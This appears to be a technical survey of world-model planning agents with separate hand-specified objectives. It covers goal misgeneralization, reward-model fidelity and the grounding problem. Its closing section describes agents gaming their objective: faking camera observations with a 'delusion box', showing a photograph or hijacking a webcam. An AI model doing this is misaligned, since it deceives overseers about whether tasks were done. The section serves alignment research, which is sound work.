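# Agents that plan with a learned world model against a hand-specified objective

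## What these agents are and why their objective is kept separate

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. One family of agents chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and has three parts. The world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. People write or choose the explicit objective, a function that scores predicted outcomes. The planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome scores best.

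*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) traces the use of predictive models in decision-making to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. Engineers built most of those early models by hand, as equations or simulators, whereas neural networks now learn the model from raw data such as video. An engineer who writes the equations of a crane also picks the variables, such as the angle of the cable and the position of the load, and can state the goal in the same variables. A neural network learns its own variables during training, and nobody names them. The central difficulty with these agents is stating a goal in terms of such variables.

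### One decision, from camera image to action

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tested whether a robot arm could pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere on a table. They used arms in two laboratories, neither of which appeared in the training data, and each arm had a single low-resolution camera. Their system is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that learns to predict its own internal representations instead of pixels.

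A decision starts with a camera image, which a network called the encoder turns into a latent state, the vector of learned numbers that the world model uses to represent a situation. Here that is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 1,408 numbers at each, about 360,000 in all, and no single number has an assigned meaning. The encoder learned to produce them from more than a million hours of internet video, by predicting the representations of parts of clips that the researchers had masked out.

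The researchers also supply a photograph of the cup in the gripper. The same encoder turns it into a second latent state, which serves as the goal.

Now the planner draws 800 candidate actions at random. Each consists of seven numbers, of which three shift the gripper, three turn it, and one opens or closes it. For each candidate, a second network, the predictor, computes the latent state that should follow. The objective then scores that prediction by adding up the sizes of its differences from the goal at every position in the vector. Engineers call a score that should be made small a cost. The planner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores, draws new ones around them, and repeats, for ten rounds. The arm carries out the resulting action, a movement of at most about 13 centimetres. Then the camera takes a new picture and the computation starts over. One decision takes 16 seconds on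 one graphics card.

After four such decisions, the software switches to a second photograph, which shows the cup near its destination. Ten decisions later, it switches to a third, which shows the cup in place. The cup reached its destination in eight of ten trials in each laboratory. Octo, a network that the same researchers fine-tuned to map images directly to actions, succeeded in two of ten trials in one laboratory and one of ten in the other. Ten trials is a small sample, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

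Assran and colleagues trained the predictor on under 62 hours of robot video and left out any record of which task the arm was doing or whether it succeeded. They specified the task only after training, using photographs.

### The general form

Written generally, the agent solves this problem at each decision:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(\hat z_{t+1}, a_t) \qquad \text{where} \quad \hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t)$$

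Here $o$ is the current observation, $\mathrm{enc}$ the encoder, $\mathrm{pred}$ the predictor, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, $\hat z_t$ the predicted latent state, $c$ the cost and $H$ the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The agent chooses the actions that minimise the summed cost of the predicted states. Some designers maximise a reward instead, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. The cup robot solves a simpler version in which only the last predicted state has a cost and the plan is one step long.

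In model predictive control, an agent plans a few steps ahead, executes the first of them, observes the result and plans again. Each prediction feeds into the next, so errors grow along the plan, and a fresh observation stops them from carrying over into the next plan. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) give this reason for replanning in *LeWorldModel*, which describes a small JEPA for simulated control tasks.

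The agent learns two of the functions in the formula, $\mathrm{enc}$ and $\mathrm{pred}$, through training. The third, $c$, does not have to be learned, and in these agents people specify it.

### Goals inside weights, and goals learned from ratings

The usual alternative is a policy, a function that maps observations to actions without comparing predicted outcomes when it acts. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights so that its actions produce more reward. The reward function can be explicit during training, but afterwards only the weights determine the actions, and whatever goal the policy pursues is implicit in them.

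That goal can differ from the one its designers rewarded. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies one such policy, a network with 3.5 million parameters that learned to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network often steered to the corner and ignored the cheese. No line of code specified what the network was pursuing, so the researchers had to analyse its behaviour statistically to find out.

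*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the phenomenon. The designers train a policy on a reward $R$, the intended objective. In a changed environment, the policy still acts capably but appears to optimise some other reward $R'$, the behavioural objective, and so earns little of $R$. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that this can happen even when all the feedback in training was correct. In its example, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When later paired with an "anti-expert" that visits them in a wrong order, the agent keeps following and collects penalties. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored maze policies on reaching the corner, a goal never used in training. The results suggest that policies that did badly at finding cheese were still competent at finding the corner.

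A planner with an explicit objective cannot drift in this particular way, since the $c$ it uses in deployment is the $c$ that people gave it. A world model does not provide this protection by itself. As Maes and colleagues write in *stable-worldmodel*, "a world model is not itself a policy", and developers can also use one to train a policy, in which case the goal ends up in the policy's weights.

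An objective can also be learned, by training a network to reproduce people's comparisons or grades of recorded attempts at a task. Like a hand-written cost, the network sits in its own module, but nobody can read what it rewards. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automatic evaluators of robot behaviour on 1,117 videos of real robots. Most of the evaluators were networks trained for this purpose or general vision-language models. A common check on such evaluators is whether their scores rise over the course of a successful demonstration. A control that used only elapsed time scored higher on this check than every evaluator. On videos where the robot lost ground or failed to finish, the scores of nearly two thirds of the evaluators mostly tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

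How much this matters depends on how the evaluator is used. Sorting finished attempts into better and worse needs only a rough ranking, which the best evaluators provide. But an optimiser tends to find cases where the score doesn't match success at the task, so Liang and colleagues conclude that an evaluator needs more fidelity the harder something optimises against it. They cite an experiment in which training a policy against a fixed learned reward raised both its success rate and the rate at which it handled the wrong object. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduces two evaluators of this kind, warns that small reward mistakes can meaningfully affect how well a policy improves.

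### What counts as hand-specified

The clearest case is a formula over measured quantities. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the classic example from control theory, the quadratic cost

$$c(s, a) = s^\top Q s + a^\top R a.$$

The vector $s$ lists how far each measured quantity lies from its target, $a$ lists the control efforts, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each deviation and each effort counts. In robotics, Liang and colleagues describe the objective as a distance to the target plus a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. Such a function is hard to write well, and Zhu calls it an engineering problem in itself, since a designer may want to weigh task success against time, energy and safety.

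A program adds conditions and stages to the formula. Liang and colleagues list several systems, including Eureka, that prompt a language model to write this reward code for each task. People then write less of the code, but they can still read and edit it before a planner uses it.

With a target image, as in the cup task, people choose the picture and a general rule does the scoring. This takes little effort from the user, but the picture, though detailed, specifies the goal imprecisely because nothing in it indicates that the cup matters and the lamp behind it doesn't.

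People can also specify what an agent must avoid by labelling example situations as acceptable or forbidden. A classifier trained on those labels then classifies states that nobody labelled. The resulting objective is partly explicit and partly learned, because people decide what "forbidden" covers and can relabel the examples, but the exact boundary is learned from the data.

### Why keep it apart

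A person can read a separate cost function and add terms to it, which is much of its appeal for safety. In his lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposes an architecture of this kind, with safety terms beside the task term. He wants systems that are controllable "By design, not by fine-tuning".

The objective can also change while the model stays the same. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) used one eight-billion-parameter world model to plan towards a single goal photograph per task. Without task-specific training, it succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one and 27% at picking one up and placing it. They also tested $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy that takes its instructions as text, which succeeded in 53% of attempts at pick-and-place but 5% at grasping and 0% at lifting. The researchers suspect that words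 like "lift" were rare in its training data, a problem that a goal image avoids. They treat the comparison as context only, since the two systems differ in training as well as in how they receive a goal. Still, the planner showed the pattern one would hope for from a separate objective, with success falling as the tasks got harder and no task failing entirely because of how an instruction was worded.

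Keeping the objective separate also lets engineers test the world model and the cost independently. Zholus and colleagues measured how well their models predicted recordings from scenes outside the training data, which requires no goal, and found that this prediction error was strongly correlated with planning success. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) tests the cost instead, replacing it while holding the world model, controller and test cases fixed. In one example, an agent that minimises the plain distance between latent states stops near a wall. With a cost based on reachability, meaning the number of steps between two states, it goes around through the doorway. An engineer can trace the failure to the cost only because the cost can be replaced separately. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) also changes only the cost, keeping the encoder and predictor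 frozen.

Planning takes more computation at the moment of acting than running a policy does, because a planner has to evaluate hundreds or thousands of candidates, while a policy produces an action without any search. When Assran and colleagues switched to Cosmos, a much larger model that generates video, each action took four minutes, and a full pick-and-place would have taken over an hour. Smaller models have reduced planning time. LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second on its simulated tasks.

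### What separation does not give

The cost in the cup task is a one-line formula that sums absolute differences. Each of its roughly 360,000 terms compares two unlabeled numbers, and no term stands for the cup. Even a reader who knows which component holds the objective and how it is calculated can't tell from the formula whether a low cost means that the cup is in the right place or that the arm and the lighting look about right. Making an objective refer to the right features of a learned latent state is called the grounding problem.

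The feature a designer cares about may also be hard to recover from the latent state. LeWorldModel's latent state has only 192 numbers, and Maes and colleagues trained small extra networks to recover physical quantities from it. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cube, they recovered the position of the robot's hand almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998 between estimated and true values, but the correlation for the hand's orientation was only 0.213. An objective such as "keep the hand turned towards the handle" is easy to write as a formula, but this model's latent state would provide very little of the information needed to compute it.

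Better prediction does not by itself fix an objective that refers to the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner's reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate model of how the world changes can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

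## How planners use a learned model, and where the objective sits

LeWorldModel, the small JEPA from the previous section, is a good system to follow through one plan because it has so few parts.

Maes and colleagues tested it on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent, drawn as a blue dot, pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position and angle. The agent can't grip the block. The goal is a picture from later in the same recorded attempt as the starting picture, so the researchers know that the agent can reach the goal within 25 time steps.

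### One plan, step by step

The search procedure is the cross-entropy method, which the cup robot also used. It keeps a probability distribution over plans and in each round narrows it around the plans that score well. A plan for Push-T is 25 small movements in two dimensions, or 50 numbers. The predictor takes the movements in blocks of five, so it reaches the end of a plan in five predictions.

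1. The encoder turns the current picture and the goal picture into latent states of 192 numbers each. The goal's latent state is $z_g$.
2. The planner draws 300 plans at random from a Gaussian distribution. In the first round each of the 50 numbers has mean 0 and variance 1, so the plans are aimless.
3. For every plan, the predictor computes the latent state after the first block of movements. It then combines that prediction with the second block to compute the next state, and so on up to the final predicted state $\hat z_H$, where $H$ is 5.
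4. The objective gives the plan a cost, the squared distance between its final state and the goal: $C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$.
5. The planner keeps the 30 plans with the lowest cost and throws away the other 270.
6. It refits the distribution to the plans it kept. Their average becomes the new mean, and their variance becomes the new variance.
7. It draws 300 new plans and repeats the cycle, for 30 rounds on Push-T and 10 on the other tasks. The mean of the last distribution is the plan.
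8. The agent carries the plan out, takes a new picture and plans again.

One plan on Push-T therefore requires scoring 9,000 candidates and making 45,000 predictions. A small latent state keeps the computing time manageable. DINO-WM, an older world model that represents each picture with about 200 times as many vectors, takes up to 48 times as long to plan.

The method uses only the scores, so any function that returns a number can serve as the objective, including a program with many conditional branches. Maes and colleagues note that the method can settle on a local optimum rather than the best plan, and that its performance worsens as the number of action dimensions grows.

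The agent carries out all 25 movements before it takes a new picture. Each test on Push-T allows 50 time steps, so the agent makes at most two plans and has only one chance to correct a bad one using a new observation. Many controllers replan after executing only part of a plan. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that this can make a good model look bad. The cost in step 4 scores only the end of the plan, which such a controller never reaches because it replans first. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead fixed the results on Push-T and on a navigation task, and scoring every step helped more widely. So even with the goal picture and the distance formula fixed, a designer still has to choose when the formula applies.

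### What the distance depends on

A small distance means a well-placed block only if training has arranged the latent states that way. The training loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error, the squared distance between the latent state that the predictor computes and the one that the encoder produces from the next picture. Minimizing this term alone allows a useless solution, called collapse, in which the encoder maps every picture to the same vector and the predictor always outputs that vector. Collapse would ruin planning because every plan would end at distance zero from every goal.

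SIGReg, short for Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer, prevents it. It pushes the latent states in a batch of training data, written $Z$, to spread out like a Gaussian cloud with the same variance in every direction. Testing directly whether a cloud in 192 dimensions has that shape is hard, so SIGReg projects it onto $M = 1{,}024$ random directions $u^{(m)}$ and tests each one-dimensional shadow separately:

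$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(Z u^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the Epps–Pulley statistic, a standard measure of how far a set of numbers departs from a normal distribution. The justification is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which a distribution matches the target if all its one-dimensional projections do. The weight $\lambda$, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs tuning, and the success rate on Push-T stays above 80% for values from 0.01 to 0.2.

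The Push-T training data are 20,000 recorded attempts by an expert, without rewards or task labels. People therefore wrote the distance formula, but the data and the training loss determine which differences between two scenes produce a large distance.

*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports percentage success rates for LeWorldModel and two other world models that plan by latent distance, PLDM and DINO-WM. LeWorldModel and PLDM learn their encoders from scratch, while DINO-WM uses a pretrained one, DINOv2, an image network trained on about 124 million pictures. In the Two-Room task, a dot must pass through a door. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must reach a given pose, and in Cube, a robot arm must move a cube.

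| World model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 |
| PLDM | 97 | 78 | 78 | 65 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 |

LeWorldModel does worst on Two-Room, the simplest of the four tasks. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg forces the latent states of a scene with very little variety to spread across far too many dimensions. Yet a linear readout, a simple function trained to extract a named quantity, recovers the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latent state with a correlation of 0.996, the same as for PLDM. Since the planner still misses more often even though the latent state contains the position, the researchers conclude that the problem is outside the latent state, perhaps in the predictor or the planning procedure.

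Gao and Xu's own model predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions at once instead of chaining single steps. This halves the planning time and raises the average success rate over the four tasks from 85.8% to 90.5%. They also tried an addition to the objective. Their model can predict the end of a plan in one jump or in two, and if the two predictions disagree, the plan pays a penalty:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2 + \beta \, \lVert \hat z_H - \tilde z_H \rVert_2^2$$

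where $\tilde z_H$ is the two-jump prediction and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The average rose again, to 92.0%. The extra term needed no retraining.

### Planning by gradient

The cross-entropy method treats the world model as a black box. But the predictor and the cost are both differentiable, so a computer can also work out how a small change in each of the plan's 50 numbers would change the cost, and shift them all in the direction that lowers it:

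$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \, \nabla_{a} C\big(\hat z_H(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the whole plan and $\eta$ is the step size. Training a neural network uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the actions change.

Gradient-based planning in principle gets more information from each prediction than random sampling does, but the results are mixed. On Push-T with LeWorldModel, the sampling-based cross-entropy method succeeded in 96% of attempts, Adam (a gradient method that adapts its step sizes) in 84% and plain gradient descent in 26%. With PLDM as the world model, Adam and the cross-entropy method had about the same success rate, at 80% and 78%.

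The shape of the task explains much of this. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, ran four planners on the same models. Adam did best on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where moving straight towards the goal works. The gradient methods did very badly in mazes and rooms with walls. No small change improves a plan that ends against the wall nearest the goal, because the route through the door starts by moving away from the goal. Random sampling sometimes finds that route. Terver and colleagues also point to a possible remedy from Parthasarathy and others (2025), who trained world models on deliberately disturbed states and actions. This smoothed the cost function and made gradient planning much more successful.

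Gradient-based planning also restricts the objective. A program that returns only "success" or "failure" gives the planner no gradient to follow, so the engineer has to write a smooth objective.

### From an editable formula to a trained policy

In LeWorldModel, the objective stays outside the learned parts until planning. In other agents with a learned world model, it sits elsewhere, and the main designs can be ordered by how much of the objective is inside the network.

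PETS (2018) was an early agent that planned with a learned model against a hand-specified objective. Its model predicted measured quantities, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and its cost was a formula over the same quantities. To change the task, an engineer rewrote the formula. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) places PETS among the systems that modelled measured states before researchers extended the approach to images.

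Visual foresight, from 2017 and 2018, predicted future video frames from a camera. Because it had no joint angles or object positions to put into a formula, a person set the goal by marking a pixel on an object and the spot where it should end up. The planner then looked for actions that would move the pixel there in the predicted video. The objective still referred to something a person could see and point at. However, planning took a lot of computation because the model had to predict whole images for every candidate plan.

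DINO-WM, PLDM, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC (the cup robot's model) predict latent states instead and score them by their distance from the latent state of a goal picture. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel square the distance at the end of the plan, V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences, and PLDM sums the distance over every step, which favours plans that reach the goal early. A user can change the task by supplying another picture, and an engineer can change it by editing the formula. Neither requires changing the world model. Unlike visual foresight, these methods don't give the user a way to select one object and ignore the rest.

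PlaNet (2019) put the objective inside the world model as a learned reward predictor. Its designers wrote a reward function in code that scored every step of the agent's experience in a simulator, and the world model learned to predict those scores along with the images. At run time, PlaNet used the cross-entropy method to search for the plan with the highest total predicted reward. The planner couldn't run the reward code itself because the code needed the simulator's exact state, and the planner had only latent states. TD-MPC2 (2024) also planned with a reward predictor, and added a learned policy that suggested good candidate plans to start from.

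MuZero (2020), which mastered chess, Go, shogi and Atari games, trained its entire latent state, not just a separate reward predictor, to predict the reward, the value (the total reward still to come) and the policy (the moves worth trying). The latent state didn't have to retain anything about the game that was irrelevant to those predictions. Retraining only the reward predictor might therefore not be enough for a new task, because the latent state may lack the information the task needs.

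Zhou and colleagues trained several world models on the same recordings with all rewards removed, then used them to plan towards goal images in 50 test cases per task. On the four tasks scored by success rate, TD-MPC2 never succeeded. DreamerV3, which learns from reconstructing images as well as from rewards, reached 100% on two navigation tasks, 64% on an arm task and 30% on Push-T, while DINO-WM scored between 90% and 98% on all four. TD-MPC2 was at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to work without rewards, but the result shows that its latent state depends on having a reward to learn from.

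The last agents in this sequence are the Dreamer series, from the first version in 2020 to Dreamer 4 in 2025. These agents learned a world model, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on experience imagined by that model. After training, the policy chooses actions directly, and Maes and colleagues point out that the world model is no longer needed. The reward is no longer needed either, and the goal is encoded in the policy's weights.

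| Design | What scores a plan at run time | How to change the task |
|---|---|---|
| PETS | A formula over measured quantities | Edit the formula |
| Visual foresight | Where a marked pixel ends up | Mark another pixel or target |
| DINO-WM, PLDM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel | Distance to the latent state of a goal picture | Supply another picture or edit the formula |
| PlaNet, TD-MPC2 | A network trained to predict hand-coded rewards | Write a new reward, relabel the data, retrain the network |
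| MuZero | Networks that predict reward, value and policy | Retrain, probably including the latent state |
| Dreamer to Dreamer 4 | Nothing, since a policy acts without a search | Retrain the policy |

An operator of PLDM can change the task at run time, between one decision and the next. An operator of PlaNet can still add a penalty to the total that the planner maximises, but the main part of the objective is a set of learned weights, and changing it requires more training. Dreamer has no such total, so its operator cannot add a penalty in this way.

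Some designs fall between these rows. TD-JEPA (2026), as Terver and colleagues describe it, learns a set of features during one to two million training steps and can then act on a new reward function immediately, without any search. The reward has to be a weighted combination of those features, so training limits how far a user can edit the objective. A goal-latent planner accepts any function of the latent state as its cost. It can also need much less training, with a few thousand steps enough for small models on simple simulated tasks, but it has to search at every decision.

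### Does an editable objective help on new tasks?

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared PLDM with five methods that learn a policy, using 23 datasets of recorded movement without rewards. Four of the five train goal-conditioned policies, networks that take the current state and a goal and output an action. The fifth, HILP, learns a latent space in which distance is proportional to the number of steps between two states, plus a policy that can move in any direction through that space. In most of the tests, the agent is a dot that must get from one room to another through a door.

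With plenty of good recordings, PLDM had the lowest success rate, at 80%, compared with 86% to 96% for the goal-conditioned policies and 100% for HILP. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM learns only how the world responds to actions, so recordings of skilled movement help it little.

The ranking changed when the data got worse. The researchers removed every recording in which the dot passed through the door, so that a method had to combine what it had learned in each room. Success rates fell to between 8% and 26% for the goal-conditioned policies and to 34% for PLDM, while HILP stayed at 100%. But with only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded almost half the time and beat all the others. It was also the only method that did well in mazes with layouts it had never seen, even after training on just five layouts.

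The test that bears most directly on the objective put a second dot in the rooms, which chased the first along the shortest path. The agent now had to stay away from a given state instead of reaching it. PLDM's ordinary cost for a plan is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert z_g - \hat z_{t+1} \rVert$$

Without retraining anything, the researchers replaced the goal with the chaser's state and reversed the sign of the objective, so that the planner maximized distance instead of minimizing it. The goal-conditioned policies couldn't attempt this task because the only task input they accept is a state to reach. HILP could attempt it by moving in the opposite direction through its latent space, but PLDM escaped more often and stayed further from the chaser.

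This is good evidence that a separate cost can give an existing model a new task. But the change of task is about as small as possible, since avoiding a state uses the same distance as reaching it, with the opposite sign. An instruction such as "stay out of the left-hand room" would need a cost defined in terms of a room, which a change of sign can't provide.

This flexible planning is also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode that a goal-conditioned policy finished in 0.12 seconds. The test environment, a dot moving through a maze, is much simpler than a robot's, as Sobal and colleagues acknowledge.

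### Results on real robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the approach on robots. Besides moving the cup to a new place, they had V-JEPA 2-AC reach for positions, grasp objects and carry them, again with ten trials per task in each laboratory. Both V-JEPA 2-AC and the policy Octo reached the target position every time, but V-JEPA 2-AC did better on most tasks that involved handling an object. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, against 15% and 0% for Octo. It picked up the box and placed it correctly in 65% of trials, against 10% for Octo. The two were nearly level at carrying the box, with 75% for V-JEPA 2-AC and 70% for Octo.

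The researchers also mapped the cost of many possible movements for one reaching task. The correct movement was 10 centimetres along one axis, but the cost was lowest at about 5. A planner that minimises this cost moves the arm in the right direction but stops short. Because the planner replans after every movement, the arm can cover the remaining distance in later steps, and in the reaching tests it ended within 4 centimetres of the target.

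Assran and colleagues kept the same kind of objective and replaced V-JEPA 2-AC with the video model Cosmos. The arm still reached its target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place, so the objective alone doesn't explain V-JEPA 2-AC's results. But the comparison isn't quite even, because Cosmos is so slow that the researchers gave it 80 candidates per round instead of 800.

People also did part of the planning, since the objective they specified for pick-and-place consisted of three photographs and the number of decisions the arm would make toward each. Without the intermediate photographs, the planner would have to look many steps ahead. Assran and colleagues say this is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

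Terver and colleagues later found a mistake in the code behind these results. Part of V-JEPA 2-AC's training was meant to teach the predictor to continue from its own predictions, but the error taught it to repeat the prediction it had just received. After they fixed this and retrained the model, its planned actions came much closer to those of human operators in recorded robot videos, so the robot trials may understate what the design can do. When they turned the faulty model's predictions back into images, those looked about as good as the corrected model's, so checking the images would not have revealed the problem.

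### Which design choices matter

Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time, training and testing each variant on simulated navigation and arm tasks and on data from real robots. For the real arm, they planned from the first and last frames of 16 videos and measured how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones, without running the robot.

L2 distance, which is based on squared differences, beat V-JEPA 2-AC's sum of absolute differences with every planner and model tested. The cross-entropy method with L2 distance was the best combination overall, though on the robot data a general-purpose optimiser from the Nevergrad software library did equally well without tuning.

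The encoder mattered too. Encoders of the DINO family, which learn from still images, were clearly better than the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. Terver and colleagues think this is because DINO separates objects sharply, so moving one object changes only a few parts of the latent state. In V-JEPA's latent states, information about different objects overlaps, which makes it harder for the predictor to learn how each one moves.

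Larger encoders and deeper predictors improved planning on videos of real robots but not on the simulated tasks. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a larger latent space makes the search harder because the planner has to distinguish nearby states in more dimensions. Predictors for simulated tasks did best when trained to continue from their own predictions for two steps, and those for real robots did best with six.

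The system that combined the best choices had a success rate of 79% on a simulated task with a wall, compared with 64% for DINO-WM, and 70% on Push-T, compared with 66%. On the robot videos it scored 48, compared with 39 for DINO-WM and 43 for the corrected V-JEPA 2-AC. V-JEPA 2-AC did slightly better on a simulated placing task, with 33% against 31%, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

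Comparisons like these hold only within one study. DINO-WM's success rate on Push-T is 66% in Terver and colleagues' tests, 74% in Gao and Xu's, 90% in Zhou and colleagues' and 92% in one of Maes and colleagues' tables. The set-ups differ in details, such as whether the model also receives the agent's position, and those details can change the success rate by more than most of the improvements the papers report.

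Terver and colleagues also warn that a model can predict the results of many actions accurately and still fail at planning, which qualifies the strong link between prediction error and success that Zholus and colleagues found. An experiment by Terver and colleagues suggests one reason. On Metaworld, a model that worked from images alone brought the arm close to the goal, but the arm then swung back and forth without settling. Near the goal, a small movement of the arm hardly changes the latent state, so the cost is almost flat. Models that also received the arm's measured position, and planned with a cost that included it, did consistently better.

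## The grounding problem: stating an objective in learned variables

An engineer can put a robot arm's measured position into a formula, but no sensor measures most of what people want from an agent, such as whether a cup is clean. The designer has to define such an objective over the agent's observations or its latent state.

Observations look like the easier choice because people can interpret them. A designer can mark the camera images that show a clean cup and reward the agent for producing more like them. But the agent can produce such an image either by washing the cup or by putting a picture of a clean cup in front of the camera, and both get the same score.

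### Rewarding the picture instead of the thing

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this shortcut with an imaginary device called the delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function $d$ to every observation on its way in:

$$o_t = d(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is what the environment produces and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. The agent chooses $d$ as part of its action. The agents in the analysis are idealised learners with unlimited computing power, so their failures don't come from a lack of intelligence.

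One of them, a goal-seeking agent, gets its utility when its observations satisfy some condition, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose satisfying the condition honestly takes ten steps, while faking the observations takes three. Honest work is then worth at most $2^{-10}$, and faking is worth $2^{-3}$ if the box exists. An agent that assigns probability $p$ to the box existing prefers to fake when $p \cdot 2^{-3}$ exceeds $2^{-10}$, which happens when $p$ is above $2^{-7}$ (about 0.8%).

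Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. A reinforcement-learning agent would set its reward to the maximum, and an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly would feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these claims but not full proofs.

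*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website about the theory of AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to a diamond maximiser, an imaginary agent meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. If the objective rewards webcam pictures of diamonds, the agent can build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it those pictures, and it then has no reason to make any diamonds.

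Planners that work from goal images have this problem too. LeWorldModel's encoder computes each latent state from a camera image, so a printed photograph of the finished task that filled the camera's view would have a planning cost close to zero. The dot that acts in Push-T can't hold up a photograph because its possible actions are so limited, but nothing in the objective would prevent an agent with more actions from doing so.

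### Moving the objective into the model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. The utility is then a function of the model's internal states $z$, averaged over what those states might be:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and his satisfaction depends on that belief rather than on anything he can currently see.

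He then shows in a toy environment why such an agent would not use a delusion box. Three hidden on/off variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance at each step that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent sees two of the three and can overwrite what it sees. It earns a point whenever it sets a switch to match the unseen third variable. If it overwrote its observations, it would miss the random changes and guess the third variable less accurately, so its expected utility would fall. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise finds no incentive for self-delusion when utility depends only on the inner state.

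Hibbard acknowledges that this protection has limits. In an environment without randomness, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. The protection also depends on the model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone whose model classifies a pistol on the table as a hair dryer.

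In the toy environment, Hibbard specified the variable in the agent's utility function in words, as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe. This worked only because the learned model contained exactly one such variable. He also considers a realistic objective, a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would have to find matches for "John Smith" and "healthy" in its learned model. Hibbard suggests giving it descriptions, photographs and recordings to help, but he assumes that matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe them.

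So moving the objective from the observations to the model removes a reason to fake the observations, but it creates the grounding problem.

### The problem stated formally

Let $s$ be the state of the world and $o = g(s)$ the picture that a camera takes of it. People care about variables they understand, such as the position of a cup or the distance between a knife and someone's hand. Write these as $y = h(s)$, where $h$ now stands for the function that picks them out, and write people's utility as $U(y)$. The planner has only latent states, so it needs a cost of the form

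$$c(\hat z) = -U(\varphi(\hat z)) \qquad \text{where} \quad \varphi(\mathrm{enc}(g(s))) \approx h(s)$$

for every state $s$ that the agent might bring about. The function $\varphi$ translates from the model's variables to people's variables. Training produces the encoder and the predictor, but it doesn't produce $\varphi$, because neither $U$ nor $h$ appears in the prediction loss.

Sometimes an objective can't be written as a function of the latent state because the latent state lacks the necessary information. If the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, no function of that state can tell them apart. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder to turn LeWorldModel's latent states back into images. On the cube task, the decoded predictions kept the overall layout of the scene but lost some information about the angle of the robot's hand.

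*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) measured a similar loss by training readouts to recover the hand's rotation. The correlation with the true value was at most 0.11 from LeWorldModel's latent states and 0.50 from those of the pretrained image network DINOv2. It was 0.98 for a world model whose training also used the robot's physical state. A low correlation doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a more powerful readout might find it. But the 0.98 result shows that training on prediction alone made the rotation much harder to recover than it needed to be.

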